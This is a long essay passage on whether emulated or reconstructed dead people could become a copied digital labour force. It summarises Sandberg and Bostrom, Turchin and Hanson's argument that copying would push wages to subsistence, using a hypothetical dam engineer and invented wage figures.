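# Dead people reconstructed and copied as a digital labor force

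## What it would mean to put the dead to work

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning one brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model, called an emulation, that behaves as the original would. Because an emulation is a file, its owner can save it as a template and start as many running instances, or copies, as the hardware allows.

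The economist Robin Hanson argues that copying workers would push wages down to subsistence, which for a copy is mainly the price of hardware and energy. The dead are one possible source of such workers. A few left preserved brains, and most people who died recently left large records. If either is enough to rebuild a competent worker, an employer could run thousands of copies of somebody who never agreed to it.

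Suppose an engineer named Hanne Vik inspected dams for forty years and died at sixty-eight. Her firm's servers hold her emails, her inspection reports and recordings of site meetings. Colleagues remember that she could hear trouble in a spillway gate before the instruments detected it. The firm now has more dams than engineers and would like Vik back, ideally as forty copies. In theory, it could try to reconstruct her from her brain or from her records.

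### Two routes back

The scanning route needs the brain itself, in good condition. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Approaches to Technological Resurrection* lists ways to preserve it: cooling it to about −196 °C, fixing it with chemicals, or slicing it first so that the fixative soaks in faster. Older methods may not be good enough, since formalin, which researchers have used since the nineteenth century, seems to damage the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another.

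Technicians would then cut the tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from section to section while people corrected its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes this process and what it misses. The images show which neurons connect, but very little of the chemistry that helps set how strongly one neuron drives another, such as the type of receptor at a synapse. With a laboratory animal, researchers can partly compensate by recording neurons while the animal is alive and tuning the model until it fires in the same way. Nobody made such recordings of Vik, so her model's builders would have to infer how her neurons behaved from their structure, which is still an unsolved problem.

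A scan could still capture things that Vik never put into words. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulating an individual brain requires the model to keep most of that brain's memories and skills. An emulation that met this standard should keep her ability to hear when a gate is failing.

Most dead people have no preserved brain, so the other route starts from traces, the records that a life leaves behind. A reconstruction is a model of a dead person inferred from these traces. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) gives a detailed theory of how reconstruction might work. Turchin also advocates it, and the paper doubles as a manual for people who want to record themselves for a future revival. Useful traces, according to Turchin, include letters, internet history, security-camera footage, relatives' memories and DNA, but all of them have gaps. People post what is in fashion and leave out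 what would embarrass them, relatives' memories are biased, and Vik's DNA would hold nothing that she learned on a dam.

Zanichelli and colleagues use a diary to explain the difference between imitating a person's output and emulating the brain behind it. A language model trained on a diary can pick up the diarist's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to single out the brain that wrote it. Vik's archive has the same weakness, which would hurt her firm. One of her reports may record that she ordered a gate replaced. If she never wrote down what she had heard, many lines of reasoning fit the report equally well, and they would lead to different decisions at the next dam.

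### Turchin's inverse problem

Turchin treats rebuilding a person from traces as an inverse problem, one of working back from outputs to whatever produced them. Suppose a mind is a function that has so far produced a string of values. From 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 one can guess that the function is *f*(*x*) = *x*² and that 36 comes next. On Turchin's account, full recovery by this method requires that the function take less space to describe than the string it produced, that it be the simplest one that yields that string, and that somebody have enough computing power to find it.

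Size alone rules out reconstructing a brain from the records a person leaves. Turchin allows about 1,000 bits for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁷ bits in total, which is roughly 10¹⁶ bytes. He estimates that a person's speech, posture and other movement produce about a kilobyte of information per second, or 2 × 10¹² bytes over seventy years. Even a perfect record of a whole life would therefore be 5,000 times smaller than a description of the brain. Vik's archive is smaller still. If she wrote five pages every working day for forty years, she left less than 100 megabytes of text at Turchin's rate of two kilobytes a page.

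Turchin therefore gives up on the original function and looks for another that produces the same outputs, within some margin of error. He thinks the margin can be wide, because people forget much of each day overnight and behave partly at random. He estimates conscious memory at about one gigabyte, much of it unimportant, and guesses that ten megabytes of well-chosen facts would hold the essential part. A fact is worth keeping if it predicts what the person will do, sets her apart from other people and has some value. These criteria exclude the number of her fingers, which is predictive but not distinctive, and the shape of one fingernail, which is distinctive but has no value.

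Vik's archive is more than large enough, but nearly all of it concerns dams. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024), a later guide to modelling living people, advises readers to concentrate on school and university years and calls work activities "of little importance". An employer would put work first, and a company archive already reflects that preference.

Even well-chosen facts would need decoding. Turchin compares them to a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that lets outsiders identify a piece of data but not reconstruct it. Handwriting similarly identifies the writer, but nobody knows how to recover the writer's skill from the page. He therefore believes only a superintelligent AI could rebuild a person from traces, perhaps with quantum computers or by simulating the world the person lived in. The hardest step thus depends on a machine that does not exist and whose methods nobody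 can yet describe. More computing power also cannot recover a detail that left no trace anywhere, and can at most fill the gap with something likely.

Turchin names six conditions for reviving the dead and, lacking better knowledge, gives each an even chance. Personal identity must survive copying, and it must survive small errors. AI must appear, be superintelligent, be benevolent and choose to revive past people. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent, before allowing for lost data, though he suspects the real chance is higher. The even chances are placeholders, and the conditions are probably not as independent as he assumes. Vik's firm, however, needs neither a benevolent AI nor copies that are really Vik. Dropping the benevolence condition and the two identity conditions raises the result to 1 in 8. This is not a forecast either, but it suggests that exploiting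 the dead would require fewer conditions than reviving them.

### When a copy would count as the same person

Turchin offers a strict and a mild criterion for whether a copy is the same person as the original. Under the strict one, the copy must differ from the original by less than people typically change in one night's sleep. He roughly estimates that a person loses 0.1 per cent of their data overnight, so he requires the copy's behaviour to be 99.9 per cent similar to the original's. He argues that requiring more would be absurd because ordinary forgetting would erase the extra similarity within hours.

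The mild criterion allows a copy to lose as much as the last year's experiences, which he estimates may be more than half of a person's memories. He compares the copy to somebody who recovers from a serious illness with amnesia and whom everyone still treats as the same person. The copy must keep core facts such as the person's name, native language and family. Her social circle must recognise her, and she would have to recognise herself if she could somehow look at the copy from the inside.

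Turchin concedes that a reconstruction could meet only the mild criterion, since the last stretch of a life usually goes unrecorded. A worse problem is that nobody has a way to measure the 99.9 per cent figure. He counts thoughts, dreams and hidden emotions as behaviour, and for someone already dead there is little or no record of these to check a copy against.

Competence is separate from both criteria. If amnesia had erased Vik's memories of her last year, she could probably still have inspected a dam. A copy that told her jokes and knew her sister's birthday might satisfy the family but still get load calculations wrong.

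### What exists now

Neither route can restore a person today. Even Turchin and Chernyakov, who expect some form of resurrection if technology advances far enough, say that no method is currently possible. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons by 2025. Mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, and the McGovern Institute at MIT reports estimates of another ten to fifteen years for a mouse's. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming in a simulated body. The model cannot form memories, as Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains, and an emulated engineer with the same defect could not learn the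 layout of a new dam.

People now build personas. A persona is a layer of instructions, examples or further training that makes a general language model, trained on text from a great many people, imitate one of them. Turchin and Sitelew made a persona of Turchin, who was alive to correct it, by giving language models a book-length file of facts about him. After about a month's work with the models of 2024, they rated their own persona at 70 per cent on the facts of his life, 20 per cent on his style and personality, and near zero on original ideas of the sort he might have. Language models have become much stronger since, but a stronger model does not add facts to the file.

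Turchin and Sitelew also noticed that the system tended to lose the persona when asked complex questions. It then answered like an ordinary AI assistant and showed knowledge that Turchin did not have. An employer might be content with that, but it would be a stretch to say that the firm had got Vik back.

### What an employer would need

In their scale of success, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish three things that could survive in a reconstruction: the ability to fill a social role, such as doing all the tasks of a human job; conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had; and personal identity. If identity survives, the emulation continues the original person, so Vik, while alive, would have had reason to care about its future as her own. Sandberg and Bostrom admit that it is not obvious how the three relate, but they think emulation up to the level of doing a job needs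 no strong metaphysical assumptions. A supervisor can check whether a copy inspects dams properly, but checking its work would not settle whether it feels anything or whether it is Vik.

Her firm needs only the ability. Turchin and Chernyakov's category of partial resurrection covers such a customer. In it, whoever revives the dead does so for a purpose, and the purpose shapes what comes back. One variety is "reconstruction based on expected social function". Their list of likely revivers includes a friendly superintelligence and grieving relatives but, a little surprisingly, no employers, even though an employer fits the description so well.

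Identity might even be a nuisance to a firm. Turchin says that if someone brought back a dead poet, the public would expect more verse, while the poet might prefer to find out what happened to his relatives and drink in a bar. Vik might not want to work on spillways again, and a firm that could choose which of her traits to keep would have a reason to leave out that reluctance.

Whom the firm wrongs, if anyone, still depends on whether the copies feel anything and whether any of them is Vik. If they feel nothing, the firm is running software modelled on a dead woman, and any complaint is on behalf of Vik or her family. If they do feel, the firm has forty workers it could wrong, whether or not any of them is Vik.

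### Five claims

The prediction that the dead would become a digital labour force combines five claims, and each could be false while others hold.

1. Copying lowers wages. This depends on copies that are cheap to run and good enough to compete with living workers. The dead are not essential to it, since copies of living people would have the same effect.

2. Employers would use the dead. They would have living candidates too, who can answer questions and correct a model's mistakes. And a firm with access to an AI capable of rebuilding Vik might simply give that AI the dams.

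3. Employers would pick the most productive people. Turchin and Sitelew already suggest multiplying models of AI safety researchers to speed up their research. But Turchin also observes that Einstein is much harder to predict than "Mr. Smith", so the people most worth copying may be the ones whom traces capture worst.

4. The dead would have no say. Vik signed nothing, and a written refusal might not have helped her. Turchin and Chernyakov argue that refusing revival would influence only a friendly AI, because a hostile one would go ahead anyway. Whether the copies themselves could refuse or bargain is a further question.

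5. Their ability would survive. For a reconstruction this means that Vik's judgement is recoverable from what she wrote and said, and that it would still be worth having. Turchin's persona went on believing that the date was 9 March 2024. A Vik rebuilt from her archive would start with the materials and safety rules of the year she died, and would have to learn everything since.

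## Hanson's copied lawyer and the fall of wages to subsistence

The claim that copying lowers wages goes back to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which uses the example of a contract lawyer. In its scenario, people learn to emulate brains before they learn to write human-level AI. Hanson called an emulation an "upload", and later an "em". Employers still need human minds because no program can replace them, but the supply of minds no longer depends on births and schooling.

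### An offer to pay for a copy

Hanson imagines an uploaded lawyer who does not care whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. To simplify the choice, Hanson lets the original keep her job, spouse and belongings, so the copy starts with only the lawyer's mind and training.

Hanson says the lawyer might agree to be copied if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends largely on whether its wages as a contract lawyer, plus interest on any savings it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living. Suppose, with invented figures, that contract lawyers earn $60 an hour and that she would rather exist on $5 an hour than not exist. A copy would then have $55 an hour to spare.

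With that much to spare, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and body instead of needing them as a gift, and repay the lender out of its wages. The lender could be the original or a stranger, and Hanson thinks the deal might look more like a joint investment than a loan. If repayments come to $3 an hour, the copy needs to earn $8 an hour. Hanson also considers that the lawyer may like the company of her copies and dislike the competition, which could move her minimum wage up or down. Assuming the two effects cancel out, it stays at $8.

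She can take the same offer repeatedly. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market, and the fee falls to $50, then $30, then $10. She has no reason to stop at any of these prices, because even $10 is above her $8 minimum. She stops when the fee reaches $8. If another upload lawyer would accept $6, that lawyer keeps making copies, and the wage for the whole trade settles near $6.

### Why a few volunteers are enough

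In an ordinary labour market, one lawyer who will work for $6 an hour barely affects wages. She can sell perhaps 2,000 hours a year, and clients who want more must pay what other lawyers charge. Once she can be copied, she and her copies can supply every hour that clients want. Hanson concedes that some uploads, perhaps most, would reject his lawyer's reasoning. Their refusal doesn't keep wages from falling, because it leaves more work for those who accept.

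Hanson explains in a note that by "a few" he means enough uploads that they cannot conspire to keep their wages high. The only uploaded contract lawyer could ration her copies and charge far more than they cost, as a software company does with its programs. He expects some families of copies to centralise their decisions for this reason. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) sets the same condition in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, which assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other".

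The number of contract lawyers rises, but most of the old ones lose their work, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of the same woman. Hanson thinks this could suit clients, because many standardised workers can build a shared reputation. Trades that depend on creativity would suffer more from having so many identical minds. Uploads can also enter trades in which none of them has training. If the wage is high enough to cover an upload's minimum living costs and the cost of learning the job, investors will lend to copies who set out to learn it. Living people keep an advantage in work that needs a body, and Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers.

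A copy that refuses to work has very little bargaining power, because her employer can start another copy with the same training. She can demand no more than the cost of her replacement. If her whole family of copies strikes together, the employer can hire from a rival family. She also has to pay for her debts and hardware, and Hanson describes copies that run out of money and face being "evicted" from brain and body. He suggests that lenders might refuse a copy if any other copy in her family had defaulted on purpose, in which case walking out would also hurt the copies most likely to support her.

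All these copies descend from someone who consented. Hanson thought many early uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, but his wage argument still depends on what each upload will accept. Nobody knows what wage Hanne Vik, the dead dam engineer, would have accepted, and if her firm controls the template, nobody has to ask. The wage then has no personal minimum, and the firm can keep adding copies until their work no longer pays for the hardware.

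### Hanson's formula for the wage

Hanson later put the argument into one sentence, in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* Once factories can make em computers quickly, he said, the wage for each type of job must fall to the sum of three costs. The first is the rent and running cost of the hardware. The second is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. The third is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. As an hourly wage, this is

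*w* = *r* + *T* / (*N* × *h*) + *c*

where *r* is the hourly hardware cost, *T* the cost of training, *N* the number of copies, *h* the hours that each copy works before the training goes out of date, and *c* the extra payoff.

The wage depends heavily on *N*, the number of copies. In an invented example, hardware costs $2 an hour, training costs $1 million, and each copy works for one year, or 2,000 hours. Ten copies work 20,000 hours in total, so training adds $50 an hour and the wage is $52 before the extra payoff. Ten thousand copies work 20 million hours, so training adds only $0.05 an hour and the wage can fall to $2.05.

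The extra payoff is harder to estimate, but the same figures give a rough idea. If two firms each train a lawyer and split the 10,000 jobs, each must charge $0.10 an hour for each of its 5,000 copies to recover its $1 million. Competition therefore adds almost nothing to the hourly cost in a trade this size. In a trade with ten jobs, each firm would have five copies and would need to charge $100 an hour to cover training alone. The second firm may well stay out, and the first can then charge just under the price that would bring it in.

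Wages therefore fall most steeply to subsistence in big trades. The world needs a lot of contracts, but perhaps only a few dozen dams need someone who can hear a failing gate. An hour of Vik's work might stay expensive for years without making her copies any better off, because the extra money would go to whoever paid to rebuild her and teach her what had changed since her death.

An em also uses hardware while it rests. Hanson pointed out to io9 that an em who works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per working hour as one who only works. At $2 an hour, that raises the hardware cost of each working hour to $6, which gives employers a reason to limit leisure.

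Copying would end the wage premium for talent, which exists partly because able people are scarce. In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson expects wages to vary with the cost of training for a task but hardly at all with how clever or healthy the worker is. Firms would hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer be much more expensive. Copies of a brilliant dead engineer might be in great demand and still earn about the same as copies of a mediocre one.

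### Selection for willingness to work cheaply

Hanson admits that few people who would make productive uploads would work for subsistence wages today. If that stayed true, copying would stop before wages fell that low, but he argues that copying would change who the workers are.

In another invented example, ten of a thousand uploaded lawyers would accept $6 an hour and the other 990 want at least $30. All of them are worth copying while the fee is $60, but only the ten are once it drops below $30. By the time it reaches $6, there may be a hundred thousand copies of those ten, and nearly every working contract lawyer would be content with $6, though none of them has changed her mind. Biological evolution takes many generations to shift a population this far, partly because children differ from their parents, but a copy starts with exactly the values of its template.

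Investors would speed this up. Hanson expected them to seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay a loan. He also foresaw that someone might try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs, or with torture, restarting from the same saved state after each attempt. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary people differ enough to make it unnecessary.

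Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to favour the uploads who earn the most money to spend on further copies and skills, so he does not expect the survivors to be as poor as possible. Uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind, and eventually so do those who copy themselves wildly because they like the company. Leisure survives if it makes a worker more productive, but other comforts tend to disappear. A copy made for a risky venture will often run out of money and lose its hardware. Some people would regard this as dying, while others would think of it as something like forgetting a party because they had been too drunk. Hanson expects the second group to take over.

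Hanson concludes from this that most uploads would come to value life even when it is hard or short. That may be too hopeful. Lenders select for agreement and output, and they cannot easily distinguish a lawyer who enjoys hard work from one who has never learned to say no. If Vik's firm had left her reluctance out of the reconstruction, her happiness to work for her electricity would be evidence only of what her builders wanted.

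### Who gets the extra wealth

Hanson expects total wealth to rise while wages fall. He uses "total wealth" to mean the market value of all capital, which includes land, company shares and the earning capacity of everyone, including uploads. Each lawyer earns less, but there are far more lawyers, and part of what they earn goes to their lenders. A living person who owned shares in the lending firms could lose her salary and still get richer.

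This depends on who owns which assets. Hanson's example requires most non-uploads to hold a similar mix of assets, and uploads to spend a large enough share of their wages on repaying loans. He told io9 that most humans would need assets such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents to survive, and that people without them might or might not receive charity. Caplan summarized the prediction in *What the Future Holds* as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." The economist Julian Simon argued that knowledge grows faster when there are more people, while Thomas Malthus argued that a population that outgrows its output ends up at subsistence.

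Copies of the dead would be among those living on the subsistence wages Malthus described. Vik may have had a house and a pension, but her heirs have them now, so a copy of her would start with no assets and possibly a debt.

A formal version of the argument appears in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a later paper. Investors in this model can spend their money on an ordinary computer or on a machine that does a human's work, and they shift between the two until both earn the same return. The wage of a machine worker, and of any human doing the same job, then equals

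(interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the computer.

If interest rates hold steady and computer prices fall at a steady rate, wages fall at the same rate as those prices. Hanson's numerical example has prices halving every two years. At that rate, the hypothetical lawyer's wage would fall from $60 an hour to below $2 in ten years. World output would meanwhile grow by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent, doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

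Hanson says that wages in this model "might well fall below human subsistence levels" if machines need less to subsist than people do. He allows one exception, in which capital owners keep paying for services that only humans can provide. If these services keep a constant 5 per cent share of output, human wages rise with the economy, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

### Can wages fall below what a person needs to eat?

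Tabarrok (2025) took up the same question about AI in general in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is better at everything gains by specialising and buying the rest from others. A professor might be the fastest worker on an assembly line, but working there would take time away from teaching. Tabarrok argued that AIs would also be limited in number, and so would leave some work to people. For three centuries, growing populations and better transport have made ordinary workers compete with many millions of people, including some who are better at any conceivable task, and incomes have risen.

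Charles Dillon's *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out a gap in this reasoning. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to get the most output, but not what anyone earns, so a person could have work and still be unable to buy food.

Matthew Barnett argued in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI that wages could fall to subsistence level. Tabarrok's reply, *What about the horses* (2025), sets out Barnett's model. It uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard equation in which labour and capital multiply each other's effect, and it treats AI workers as perfect substitutes for people. Billions of AI workers therefore enlarge the labour force. As more workers share the existing machines and buildings, each extra worker adds less, and wages fall. Investors then build more capital, which should eventually bring wages back up, but the AI workforce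 may grow faster than they can build. If the good sites for factories are already taken, wages may stay lower even after the building is done. Barnett's prediction is only about wages, and he expects people to live comfortably on investments, charity or government support.

Tabarrok objects that AIs are not perfect substitutes for human workers. They would be only if one AI could replace the same number of people in every task. An AI that can replace a thousand software engineers but only two economists is an imperfect substitute, so people gain by specialising alongside it. Even graduates and non-graduates are imperfect substitutes for each other. Tabarrok concedes that this does not guarantee good pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises. But he expects new technology and more capital to raise wages too, because people can operate new machines,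 whereas horses could not drive tractors.

His objection is stronger against Barnett than against Hanson. A copied lawyer has the same strengths and weaknesses as a human lawyer, so the exchange rate between them at a desk job should be close to one for one. Copying also weakens the evidence from three centuries of population growth, when no employer could get a thousand copies of its best clerk within hours. One commenter on Tabarrok's reply estimated that producing a human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while producing an AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

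Another commenter argued that a human brain and body need something like 100 watts, so if an AI can do better work on 10, a wage that keeps the AI running would starve a person. Hanson's formula has the same consequence, because a copy can live on $2.05 an hour if that pays for its computer, but a living lawyer in most cities could not.

Labour's share of national income has also entered the debate but does not settle it. Tabarrok says that the share has stayed at 50 to 60 per cent for two hundred years and blames the recent decline on bad measurement. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) accepts the decline, from 67.8 per cent in the United States in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and still estimates that more automation would raise average wages. That estimate depends on how much capital there is per worker, and it is not obvious whether a copied lawyer counts as labour or capital.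 A million copies of her would sharply lower capital per worker if they counted as labour and sharply raise it if they counted as capital.

### Land, energy and technical progress

Hanson's lawyer example covers only one trade. Legal work becomes cheap if the number of lawyers grows while the number of other workers stays the same. Copying people in every trade would not necessarily make all work cheap, because copied builders and accountants would need contracts too. The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) compares humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the locals, and doubling both labour and capital doubles output, wages return to their old level once capital has caught up, so a lasting fall in wages across the whole economy needs some further cause.

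Land, in the broad sense of anything in fixed supply, is one candidate. As workers and machines multiply, each has less land to work with. Trammell and Korinek build on Hanson's model and give land a constant share of income. But natural resources now earn less than 5 per cent of income, so the effect is weak. With a 5 per cent share and no technical progress, their equation implies that a millionfold increase in workers and machines would only halve the wage, even if the two were perfect substitutes. Energy does not look like a tight limit either, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the power that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface.

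Resources could take a larger share of income in future. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which automated production becomes very cheap while land, energy connections and specialised computing capacity remain scarce. Rents on the scarce resources rise if and only if total spending on automated output falls. If clients spend less on contracts because copied lawyers are so cheap, they have more money to bid for houses and power. Copies need power and computers to run, so their subsistence wage would rise, and the increase would go to the owners of the power and hardware.

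The falling price of the copies themselves is a stronger reason to expect low wages. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms can turn ordinary equipment into robots that do human work, and the wage is proportional to *A*/*θ*^*α*, where *A* is general productivity, *θ* is the number of robots that a given amount of output buys, and *α* is the importance of equipment in production. If *α* is one third, halving the price of a robot lowers the wage by about a fifth. In Hanson's model it lowers the wage by half. The results differ because Hanson holds the interest rate steady, while in Trammell and Korinek's model cheap robots raise the return on capital.

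Technical progress pushes wages up by raising *A*. If robots halve in price every two years, like Hanson's computers, general productivity would have to grow by almost 12 per cent a year to keep wages from falling. Hanson's example assumes 1 per cent. Tabarrok expects AI to speed up invention enough to keep wages from falling. Barnett agrees that it could for a time, but argues that technical progress must end eventually and that wages could crash then. That end might be too far off to matter much for anybody's wages.

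Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about living workers. In his model, computers can eventually do every kind of work, and a person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace her. That value stays above zero because computing power always has other uses. He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, though some individuals may earn less. His reasoning is that a representative one per cent of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If their work were worth more there than in the AI economy, they would already have moved in a competitive market.

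The zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land, materials and energy. Restrepo admits that his argument fails if these are scarce, though he expects AI to expand their supply. In *Discussion*, their comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. They add that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and that the owners of AI might become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

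In Restrepo's argument, living people are protected because, unlike copies, they do not run on computers. A copy's wage is set by the computing power its work saves, but the copy also uses computing power to do that work. If no other machine can do the job with less, the two amounts are equal and the copy has nothing left over from its wage.

People may also keep paying for some work because a human does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. As machine-made goods become plentiful, another one adds almost nothing, and people end up spending nearly all their income on human services. According to the essay, this is unlikely in practice. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons and extra years of life, may never lose their value that way, and a concert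 takes up an evening that people might enjoy more with machine-made entertainment. The essay concludes that labour's share of income probably does approach zero, though wages could still rise. Contract law is unlikely to be an exception, since few clients would pay extra for a clause because a living person wrote it.

### Bans, minimum wages and taxes

Hanson expected voters to demand that governments intervene. He thought a ban would only delay copying unless nearly every country joined in, because some country would go ahead and some people would copy in secret. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so copying would spread more suddenly when the ban failed. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job.

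A limit on the number of copies would raise the training cost per copy, which is the second term of Hanson's wage formula. If the law allowed ten copies of each trained lawyer, training would add $50 an hour in the invented example, and copied work could not sell for less than $52 an hour. A living lawyer willing to accept $52 could stay in business. The copies would gain nothing, since the $50 would repay the training. Their employer would have an incentive to make an illegal eleventh copy, which would cost only $2 an hour.

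Hanson told io9 that a minimum wage would also tempt businesses to use hidden copies, more so the further it rose above the market wage, and that enforcement might have to be draconian. With a minimum of $15 an hour and a market wage of $2.05, one hidden copy saves its employer $25,900 a year, and ten thousand save $259 million. He also expected places with strict rules to lose out to places without them.

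That is plausible for contracts, which a lawyer can draft anywhere. It is less plausible for dams, because an inspector needs access to the site and local officials can refuse it. Hanson also told io9 that he assumes low regulation partly because it makes the analysis easier. His scenario describes what happens if governments do little, but it doesn't show that they would fail if they tried to do more.

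Hanson would rather tax uploads and their copies than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax but faster than with no uploads. He concedes in a note that, if wealth is measured per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warns that especially heavy taxes on uploads could make them more likely to rebel.

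### When another machine is cheaper

Hanson's scenario depends on emulation arriving before human-level AI. He told io9 that, at the pace AI researchers reported to him, machines would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has advanced much faster than that since the interview. By 2025, Trammell and Korinek thought systems able to do essentially all work might be close.

If AI comes first, wages may still fall, but the copied lawyer is among the workers it undercuts. No client will pay her more than the price of getting the same contract from the cheapest AI. If she needs $2 of hardware an hour and an ordinary AI can do the same hour's work for 20 cents, the wage for drafting contracts falls below her subsistence level, and nobody has a commercial reason to run her.

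## Whether employers would choose the dead

Hanson expected some of the dead to be among the first copied workers. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he expected this of cryonics patients if permission to dissect and experiment on their brains was easier to get. In another footnote, he advised patients to consider giving explicit permission. Hanson (1999) was more definite in *Re: CRYO: Reanimation options*, a mailing list post, writing that "the first uploads will be the unfrozen".

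### Frozen brains as test material

Hanson thought that early scans would probably destroy the brain, and that people would accept this for a frozen brain before they accepted it for a live one. If the procedure fails, a healthy engineer who volunteered loses the rest of her life, while a frozen patient loses only the chance that somebody will find a better way to revive her.

Another member of the mailing list asked whether patients would choose the first available technology even if it failed, say, 70 per cent of the time. Hanson replied that researchers with a good scan could try many ways of building the upload without risking the loss of the mind. A scan of someone who was alive that morning would allow the same experiments, but she would have given up a working body to wait for the results.

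Saving the scan protects the patient's data, but a badly made copy could still suffer. In the 1994 essay, Hanson expected models that were almost good enough, with mistakes in details such as how hormones regulate emotion, to go crazy or attempt suicide.

The economist James Miller developed the idea in *The Age of EM* (2017), an issue of the magazine published by the cryonics organisation Alcor. He imagined engineers who have emulated apes and want to try a human brain. They have to slice the brain to scan it, so they look for volunteers who will soon die. Almost nobody agrees, because the fears that put people off cryonics also put them off emulation. Most of the available brains therefore belong to cryonics patients, many of whom consented in advance. Miller added that people who had spent decades expecting to wake up in a strange future might cope with it better than most.

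He may have been too pessimistic about volunteers. Hanson predicted in a 1999 post that copies of the first uploads could capture a big share of all future wealth by selling their labour. Investors who believed this could offer a dying person's family a lot of money for her brain, and would need only a few people in the world to accept.

Fresh brains may also be in better condition than frozen ones. Song and Dever explain in *Brain Freeze* that perfect preservation has turned out to be much harder than the founders of cryonics expected. If ice crushed a patient's cells before the scan, repeating the modelling would not recover what those cells held.

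In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a different first generation. The scans still destroy the brain, but they are of "peak-career humans", and later scans are of younger people, who learn better. Peak-career humans are usually alive, so someone would have to persuade them to give up their bodies. However, a profile in the Alcor magazine a year later reports that Hanson still thought consenting frozen patients were a likely source of the first emulations. The two forecasts are compatible if engineers use frozen brains to get the method working and employers then look for better workers.

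### Why a few people would do most of the work

Employers now hire the second-best dam inspector because the best one is busy. If the best one can be copied, they no longer have that reason. Suppose, with invented figures, that a copy of the best inspector checks eleven gates in an eight-hour day and a copy of the second-best checks ten. Each copy runs on hardware that costs $2 an hour, or $16 a day, so a gate costs about $1.45 to check with the best inspector and $1.60 with the second-best. The owner of the best inspector's template can charge $1.55 a gate and take every job, because the owner of the other template would lose money at that price. The second-best template then earns nothing, even though that inspector is only slightly worse.

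This is compatible with the earlier prediction that copying would end the wage premium for talent. People would be copied for their ability, but a copy's pay would depend mostly on the price of hardware.

Making a template is also a fixed cost, so a second template doubles that cost and may do little that the first could not. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said that profit-seeking firms would scan the smartest and most conscientious workers they could find, along with those who adapt best to life as an emulation. He imagined trillions of copies made from a few hundred people, chosen from seven billion.

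In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls all the copies of one original a clan and expects the thousand most productive clans to earn most of the wages. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. These clans would also know one another well and discriminate against rarer ones, which would make it harder for a new original to find work. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks a thousand originals would provide all the variety the economy needs.

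Selection this severe makes it unlikely that employers would choose cryonics patients. Three hundred people out of seven billion is about one in 23 million. Alcor had 151 patients in May 2017. If they were a random sample of humanity, the chance that any of them was in the top 300 would be about 1 in 150,000. Cryonics patients are surely not a random sample, and Alcor is not the only place that stores them. But they became patients because they wanted to live longer and arranged to pay for it, which is little evidence of whether they could do a job such as inspecting a dam.

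The dead might still benefit from being among the first uploads. In the 1994 essay, Hanson argued that the first uploads would have a strong advantage if making a new upload cost much more than copying an existing one. They would have more experience, and employers would already know they could do the work. The advantage would also be strong if computers were so cheap that the first uploads could run very fast and gain years of practice before others arrived. A frozen engineer of ordinary ability could then keep a job that a better engineer would otherwise have won.

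Reconstruction from records would give employers more candidates, because far more people have died than are alive now. The best person ever to do a particular job may be among the dead, but reconstructing her would help an employer only if her records preserve what made her the best.

### What a reconstruction would have to earn

A simple calculation shows how many copies an employer would need. Suppose, again with invented figures, that reconstructing Hanne Vik costs $100,000 and that each copy earns her firm $20 a year more than the best alternative worker would. The reconstruction breaks even when

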